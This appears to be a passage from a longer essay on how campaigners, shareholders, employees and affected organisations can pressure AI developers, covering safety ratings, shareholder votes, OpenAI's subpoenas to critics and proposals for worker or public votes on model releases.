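Most campaigners can't hurt a developer by leaving as customers, and few have suffered an injury that would let them sue. They usually can't see the models they are worried about either. In April 2026 Anthropic warned selected organisations about Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, count 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations among those warned, and complain that none was a civil society group.

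Campaigners without access to a developer have to start from public information. Typically they find a promise the developer has made, show that the developer broke it, and take the finding to people with more power. Legislators can propose laws, investors can vote or sell their shares, large customers can cancel contracts, and sought-after researchers can work elsewhere.

If OpenAI had promised hospitals two months' notice before releasing a dangerous model and given them two weeks, campaigners could prove the breach by comparing the dates of the notice and the release. No developer is publicly known to have made such a promise, so campaigners would first have to get one to make it.

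### Google's late safety report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies promised to be open about how they assess severe risks and whether outsiders take part in the assessments. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. Google said the March release was "experimental" and that the card would come when the model was generally available.

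PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June and looked for support in Parliament. In August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul promise. They wanted it to publish future safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including some by the British government's AI Security Institute.

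Nobody disputed the dates, so the argument was about what counts as a release. Under Google's reading, a company could let the public use a model for weeks without having to issue a report, as long as it called the model experimental. But the Seoul text set no deadline for reports, so it was easier to prove that Google was late than that it had broken its commitment.

Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. The letter may have helped, but journalists had been complaining since April, and European rules on documenting such models had taken effect in August. The parliamentarians could have tried to turn the promise into British law, which PauseAI could not do alone, but Britain has not passed such a law.

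### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The Future of Life Institute compares the leading developers about twice a year, hoping that "reputational pressure" will push them to improve. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition and covers nine companies.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the letters into numbers (a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six results.

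The scores at the top hardly changed from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
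| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI lost a grade because its score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. xAI's fall is much too large to be explained by a grade boundary, though this was also the first time xAI didn't answer the survey. The two editions aren't strictly comparable, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and serious incidents. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* summarises the first edition, in which Anthropic led six companies with a C, so the best grade has risen by one step since 2024.

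The detailed findings are more useful to a campaign than the letter grades. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding. The institute also recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. A senator or a pension fund could ask the company for this change without knowing anything about machine learning.

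Like other ratings based on public information, the Index may favour a developer that describes its safeguards well over one whose safeguards are better, because the institute can't verify what companies say and assumes that their official reports are true. Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One gives credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall score, but OpenAI lost its C+ because of a smaller difference than that.

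### Has any company changed because of its grade?

Some companies care enough about the Index to fill in its questionnaire. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had completed the survey for the first time, giving the public important new information. Five companies also took part in 2026, although xAI had dropped out. This is a gain in openness, but a company can answer a survey without changing how it tests or releases a model.

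The Index may have had a more substantial effect on whistleblowing policies, because it gives companies credit for publishing them. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, but a year later Anthropic had too. However, SB 53 had taken effect in the meantime, and a company that has to write procedures for its staff gives up little by publishing them.

The institute itself links the fuller safety frameworks that several companies published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, and does not credit its own grades for any of them. Meanwhile, the four leading American developers were weakening their pledges to pause, knowing the institute would lower their grades for it. They apparently preferred a lower grade to a promise that might stop them from training a model.

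### Shareholder proposals borrow other people's votes

A campaigner who buys a few shares can put a request to all the other shareholders. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, someone who has held $25,000 of a listed company's shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years, can submit a proposal for its annual meeting. Her own votes hardly matter, so she tries to win the support of pension funds and asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which invest the savings of millions of people.

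Most shareholder proposals are only advice to the board, even if they pass. A large vote in favor still worries directors, because the same investors may later vote on whether to keep them. Companies sometimes agree to part of a proposal if its sponsor withdraws it before the meeting.

The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. The proposal failed at all three companies, with about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, then about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in spring 2024. A different proposal, on where Microsoft gets the data for training its AI, reached about 36% in December 2024 but also failed.

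The 17% vote for the proposal at Meta was a better result for the campaigners than it looks. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, whereas at Microsoft every share has one vote. If he voted against the proposal, more than two-fifths of the votes cast by everyone else supported it.

Even a clear majority of the other shareholders would not have been enough. In the earlier example, a founder's 15 shares carried 150 of a company's 235 votes, and the other 85 shares carried one each. Suppose someone proposes that this company give hospitals two months' notice before it releases a dangerous model. Investors with 70 of the 85 ordinary shares (82%) vote for the proposal, but the founder votes against it, so it fails with only 30% of all votes. Even if the holders of all 85 ordinary shares had backed it, it would have got only 36%. If every share had one vote, the proposal would have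 passed with 70%.

Anthropic's founders always have 50.1% of a general vote, so a proposal there can't pass if they oppose it together. At other companies, the process for getting a proposal onto the ballot has become less reliable for campaigners. In November 2025 the commission's staff said that, for the coming season, they would mostly stop reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot. A sponsor who disputes a company's reasons might therefore have to sue.

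It is hard to find a safety decision that such a vote has changed. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after Arjuna's proposal won 21% of the vote, but the company had promised an annual report in July 2023 as part of its voluntary commitments to the White House.

### The "MisAnthropic" statement

Campaigners can also try to discourage people from buying a company's shares. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic" statement. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

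The statement calls Anthropic reckless for racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of undercutting its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that benefits itself, and using its reputation for caution to win people's trust.

The charge about the pledges is the easiest to check, because Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is public. Anthropic's own words also support the charge about racing. Its filing for investors describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The lobbying charge is more debatable. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but the company also supported SB 53. The statement judges the company's conduct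 and isn't a technical test of its models, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes.

The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Verdon and Tegmark presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do next, so the list is better evidence of how widely people distrust the company than of support for any particular remedy. Tegmark's signature is consistent with his institute's ranking, in which the best of nine developers got only a C+.

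Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but it had answered similar criticism before. In September it said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM reports in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Dario Amodei gave a fuller defence that autumn in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei listed decisions that had set the company back, including its support for SB 53, the delay of Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that they did, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Amodei's list is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic only pretends to care about safety, but it does little to answer the charge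 that the company gave up its pledge to pause.

Mint reports that the listing went ahead on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Large investors normally place their orders before trading starts, so the statement came too late to deter many of them. Some may even have been encouraged to read that Anthropic was racing to build AI that improves itself. Amodei confirmed the six-week training delay twelve days after the statement, but no public evidence links the two.

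Critics had made more progress with Anthropic's draft federal bill, as the company agreed within days to revise the bill's wording on state law. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wanted to make clearer that states would keep a role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz considered this better than no concession but still unacceptable. The critics could object to specific clauses, and rewriting a draft was much easier for Anthropic than postponing a listing.

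### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Small groups that campaign against a developer can face legal demands from it. In 2025, while defending against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. A subpoena requires the recipient to hand over documents or give legal grounds for refusing, and either can be expensive for a group with few staff.

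Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, which the legislature was then considering. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for records of everyone his group had talked to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

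Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as normal in litigation. He said that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups.

Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable, because the public would want to know if a competitor were secretly paying for a campaign, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Encode and The Midas Project denied receiving his money. But the explanation doesn't cover everything OpenAI requested, since the company could have asked about funding without asking for messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

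These groups kept speaking out after the subpoenas. SB 53 became law that September, and in early 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The subpoenas' effect on other groups is harder to measure, because a group that avoids the risk has no reason to announce it.

### Whom do campaigners represent?

Campaign groups often speak for the public, but the public didn't choose them. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety answer mainly to their boards and donors. The institute got most of its money from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The center received large early grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

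Both groups also have ties to the companies they judge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind the Center for AI Safety's funder, Open Philanthropy, was another early investor in Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, has advised xAI, an Anthropic rival. These ties create conflicting incentives. The center attacked Anthropic even though Moskovitz had invested in it, which suggests that donors don't simply buy the criticism they want. Readers of a safety rating or an open letter should still know about these ties.

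The Index has a similar problem with one of its reviewers. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, is on the panel that grades OpenAI, and OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and the institute. She may well have graded the company fairly, and hers is only one of several opinions, but outsiders can't check her grades because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

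Some campaigners have a clearer mandate. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, won about 37.5% of the shareholder vote at Apple in 2024 for a proposal on AI transparency. Its leaders answer to delegates from the member unions. Members of the House of Commons who signed the letter about Gemini answer to their voters, though Browne sits in the unelected House of Lords.

A group without a mandate may concentrate on the dangers its donors and staff find most important. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of existential risk takes attention away from existing dangers such as the use of AI in war. She was criticising the companies, but campaigners also choose which dangers to emphasise. The hospital's staff might care much more about software repairs than about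 superintelligence, and they have no more say over the Future of Life Institute's priorities than over OpenAI's.

This matters less than it would for a developer, because a campaign group can't release a dangerous model and has to persuade others to act. If its evidence is bad, legislators and investors can ignore it. The hospital would probably do better to work through a hospital association, whose members fund it, choose its leaders and can leave if they dislike what it says on their behalf.

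## Would a formal vote for those affected work better?

The hospital can vote for the leaders of its hospital association, but neither the hospital nor the association has a vote at OpenAI. Several scholars and campaigners have proposed ways to give the people affected a vote. The proposals differ mainly in who would vote (employees, users or the general public) and in whether the voters could stop a release or only comment on it.

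### What could people decide under each proposal?

German employees already vote at two levels. At their workplace they can elect a works council, which has rights over matters such as working hours, staffing changes and occupational safety. Occupational safety covers only the employees' own safety, so a works council couldn't hold back a model to protect hospitals. But it could make it less risky for employees to argue for a delay. A German employer has to give the works council its reasons before dismissing anyone, so under German law OpenAI would have had to give its reasons to elected colleagues of Korbak, Wang and Balesni first.

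In larger companies, employees also elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and approves some major decisions. This arrangement is called codetermination. Employees elect a third of the board in companies with 501 to 2,000 staff and half in bigger ones, but the chair, who normally represents the shareholders, can break a tie.

Suppose OpenAI had a supervisory board of twelve and its charter required the board to approve every major release. The six employee directors vote to give hospitals two more months, and the six shareholder directors vote to release now. The chair then breaks the tie with a second vote, and the release goes ahead. But if one shareholder director has doubts and joins the employees, they win by seven to five.

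In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) proposes that AI developers have two chambers, one for investors and one for employees, which would jointly elect top management. Each could veto the company's main strategic decisions, so neither could overrule the other on them. She compares today's corporation to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. Ferreras argues that AI changes too fast for outside regulators, who will either stifle it or let the companies shape the rules, whereas employees see problems as they arise.

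If Anthropic's employees had had their own chamber, they could have vetoed the February 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and kept the pledge to pause. But vetoes protect existing rules, so investors could just as easily have blocked a stricter policy that employees wanted. There is also no track record. Ferreras says that no workers' body outside worker-owned businesses has as much legal weight as a corporate board.

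The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* offers developers a range of milder options. One is to give worker-run committees more say in decisions that management usually makes alone, though the proposal doesn't specify how much. The paper also describes how the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. Such shares, which usually give founders control, could give it to employees. Anthropic's Class E votes, by contrast, cover only a short list of special matters.

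For the public, the Collective Intelligence Project suggests a council of experts and ordinary people who serve in rotation, possibly with a seat on the company's board. An outside organisation could also hold a "golden share", which would let it stop the company from violating its mission in specified ways. If releasing a dangerous model without two months' notice were one of those violations, a hospital association with a golden share could block the release by itself.

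Another option is a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery, hear from experts and make recommendations. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent citizens' council picks the subjects for such assemblies, and the regional parliament has to debate their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. The Collective Intelligence Project considers the Belgian council effective and popular. A developer could accept the same duty to reply, or promise to adopt whatever an assembly recommended.

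A promise of that kind needs some legal force. President Emmanuel Macron told France's climate assembly that he would pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected three as soon as it reported in 2020, and his government weakened many others.

| Proposal | Who votes | What they could do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Works council | Employees | Nothing directly |
| Employee-elected directors, German style | Employees | Block it with one ally among the shareholders' directors, if it needs the board's approval |
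| Two-chamber firm | Employees and investors, separately | Block it alone, if it counts as a strategic decision |
| Worker committees | Employees | Whatever management agrees to |
| Public seat on the board | A council of experts and citizens | Cast one vote among several |
| Citizens' assembly with a duty to reply | People chosen by lottery | Make the company explain a refusal |

### Do worker directors scare off investors?

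In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that employees with power over a company would turn its assets into pay, and that investors would therefore not invest in it. AI developers need enormous sums from investors, so if this were right, few of them could give their staff a vote and still raise enough money.

A change in German law made it possible to test the prediction. Until 1994, German stock corporations of any size, except some family firms, had to reserve a third of their supervisory board seats for employees. Parliament then abolished the rule for companies with up to 500 employees that were founded on or after 10 August 1994. Older companies had to keep their worker directors permanently.

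*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares stock corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. The politicians had agreed on the cut-off at the last minute, so founders had little chance to plan around it, and the researchers found no sign that they had. To account for other differences between slightly older and slightly younger firms, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

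Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. Estimates of how much more firms paid comparable workers ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the simpler comparisons ruled out an increase above 4%. Employees' share of what the firm produced didn't grow either.

Investment didn't fall, and it may have risen. According to a summary of the study by Jäger and colleagues, firms with worker directors had 40 to 50 per cent more long-term capital, but the estimates for total fixed assets were so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The evidence for more capital per worker was somewhat stronger. A later study in Finland also found no effect on wages and no fall in investment.

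These results weaken the argument that a few elected directors would drive investors away, but the study didn't measure whether such directors make a company's products safer. None of the firms was racing to build a technology that its own staff feared, and most had fewer than 500 employees.

The wage result could be discouraging for safety. Jäger and colleagues point out that owners always keep the majority and that worker directors owe their legal duty to the company. Directors who couldn't raise their own colleagues' pay might not be able to win two months for somebody else's hospital. But pay is an unusually hard test, because it comes out of the owners' profits and German unions negotiate much of it elsewhere. Most decisions on these boards are reportedly unanimous, so worker directors may also have influence that voting records don't show.

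More investment isn't necessarily good either. A manufacturer that invests more may buy better machines, but an AI developer would probably buy more computing power and do larger training runs.

### Facebook let its users vote until 2012

Facebook tried something much broader than codetermination. After users protested against new terms of service in early 2009, it promised them a vote on any change to its main policies that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part, and otherwise it would be advisory. Facebook held three votes:

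| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new rules | Adopted the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 0.04% | 87% for the old rules | Adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 0.07% | 88% for the old rules | Adopted the new rules and ended voting |

Turnout in Facebook's user votes never came close to the 30% its rule required. In 2009 users chose the policy Facebook wanted. Facebook announced that it would ignore the rule "this time" and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). When users rejected its proposals in both 2012 votes, Facebook applied the rule.

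Facebook's last user vote was on changes that would, among other things, end users' power to approve or reject policies. The Daily Dot reports that the announcement attracted more than 20,000 comments. Of the 668,872 people who then voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing rules. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) notes that a binding result needed about 300 million votes, roughly 450 times as many as Facebook received. The company adopted the changes the next day.

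Facebook had a reasonable argument for ending the votes. The threshold became harder to reach as membership grew, as eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* explains. Users answered that a vote at least put their opposition on record. Schrage (2012), writing for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*, said that user comments and talks with regulators had led it to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and sharing data with affiliates. The comments therefore changed more of the text than the votes did.

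The low turnout doesn't prove that users were content. They had a week to compare long legal documents, and anyone who knew the threshold could see that voting was probably pointless. Facebook could have lowered the threshold, or asked a random sample of 1,000 users, which would have measured opinion to within about three percentage points. Either would have been fairer than a rule that let the company win whenever most users didn't vote. But Facebook had written the rule and could repeal it, just as Google dropped its weapons pledge.

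### Wikimedia's board decides who can stand

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, still lets its community vote on board members. The board fills five of its twelve seats itself, one belongs to Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, and volunteers and affiliated organisations select candidates for the other six. *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, explains that these "elections" are officially recommendations to the board, which makes the appointments.

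The community's position weakened in 2020, when the board replaced the requirement for community voting in the foundation's bylaws with a vaguer "nomination process". Wales had argued during the debate that the board's biggest problem was too little community control. The board approved the final text unanimously and continued to hold community votes, but the bylaws no longer required them.

In 2025, affiliated organisations shortlisted six candidates for two seats. On 1 October the board adopted a new procedure for reviewing candidates. On 3 October, five days before voting began, it announced a ballot with only four of the six. Lane Rasberry, one of the two left out, said the board had told him he lacked experience of collective decision-making in the community. A supporter replied that Rasberry had been editing for more than 15 years. The other excluded candidate, Ravan Al-Taie, had faced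 hostile press coverage that she said distorted her words.

The board's chair defended the change in a message from the Wikimedia Foundation (2025). In earlier years the board had vetted candidates after the vote, so it could have been unable to appoint a winner. Vetting them before the vote avoids that embarrassment, but it also prevents voters from showing that they want someone the board dislikes. More than 200 people and 20 organisations signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many of them refused to vote. Turnout was still about the same as in previous years.

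In July 2026 the board proposed stricter rules. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) reports that candidates would need two years' recent experience in a listed senior role, which would exclude ordinary volunteers. The board was still inviting comments in August.

Wikimedia's volunteers have sometimes won without any formal power. In January 2016 they passed a vote of no confidence in Arnnon Geshuri, whom the board had just appointed. Emails from a court case linked him to an agreement among technology companies not to recruit each other's staff. The vote did not bind the board (Fortune, 2016), but Geshuri stepped down that month. Bad publicity contributed, and it probably also helped that Wikipedia can't function without its volunteers. Facebook could disappoint 589,141 of its billion users without much harm to itself. AI researchers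 are more like the volunteers, while the hospital has even less leverage over OpenAI than those users had over Facebook.

### What would a vote add?

A vote would give people at risk some say in how much risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk on their behalf. Critics can argue that a vote with a turnout of 0.07%, like Facebook's, would only make his decision look more legitimate than it is. An assembly chosen by lottery avoids this problem because it can resemble the wider public even if most people never think about AI policy.

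People could also use a vote to remove a decision-maker, which hardly any stakeholder can do now. A director facing re-election has a reason to listen to the hospitals. But voters can punish directors only for decisions they find out about, and the public often doesn't learn how a board voted. Publishing each director's vote a few months after a release would help. A minority of elected directors would still need support from others to dismiss a chief executive.

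Elected directors also don't need the chief executive's approval to keep their seats, but an employee director may still depend on him for her job. German law forbids companies to penalise worker directors for their work on the board, and an American developer would need a similar rule. Wikimedia's experience suggests that somebody other than the sitting board should vet candidates. James Heilman, a former trustee, proposed giving the task to elected community members who had signed confidentiality agreements.

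Finally, a secret ballot protects people from pressure by their colleagues as well as their employer. Wales made this argument in July 2026, after most of the Wikimedia Foundation's American staff had signed cards in support of a union. Some had told the foundation they felt pressured, because the organisers could see who had signed. Employees at OpenAI may have felt the same pressure over the November 2023 letter. The Wikimedia union replied that insisting on a ballot gave management time to campaign against the union. A short, fixed period between the request for a vote and the vote itself would answer much of that objection.

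### Who would vote, and would they choose caution?

If everyone a decision affects should have a vote, it is hard to limit who votes. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle leads to giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. We can't tell whom a decision will affect until we know which options are being considered, and that depends on who is voting. His conclusion seems less far-fetched for a model that can attack any computer network than for most products.

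Defenders of voting can reply that every electorate, including a country's, has somewhat arbitrary borders, and that a rough boundary is better than leaving the decision to shareholders or a board that chooses its own members. For a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, a developer could start by giving a vote to the operators of hospitals, power grids and banks. It would need a different electorate for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

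Low turnout would also make a vote easier to manipulate. About 510,000 more votes for Facebook's proposals would have reversed the majority in December 2012, and AI agents could now create fake accounts far more cheaply than people could then. Identity checks would help but would put off some real voters. An assembly chosen by lottery is harder to manipulate because nobody knows in advance whom to influence, but its organizers can still influence it by choosing the experts and questions.

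Secrecy and speed are serious objections to holding a referendum on each release. A developer can't tell millions of voters how its model breaks into hospital computer systems, and a release as fast as Astra's would leave little time to organise a vote. Elected directors avoid both problems because they can read confidential test results under the same rules as other directors and meet within days. An assembly is too slow to decide on a particular release, but it could set well in advance how much notice hospitals should normally get.

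The hardest objection to answer is that voters may prefer growth to caution. Many employees own shares in their company, and users fought to get the flattering GPT-4o back. German worker directors don't necessarily see their role as slowing the company down either. Jäger and colleagues quote one at Siemens who wanted to secure the company's future "through investments and innovations". The Collective Intelligence Project itself concedes that highly paid staff can't be relied on to act in the public interest.

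Supporters of employee votes can fairly say that founders and investors have even more money at stake than employees do, and they can point to the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. An employee chamber might therefore be more cautious than the people who decide now. But its members would still be deciding for the hospital, and they mostly don't share its risks.

Giving the exposed organisations their own vote would deal with that problem more directly, although they wouldn't always vote for delay. A hospital with a good security team might want the new model as early as possible so it can find the flaws in its own software before criminals do. A smaller hospital that can't afford such a team would want the two months.
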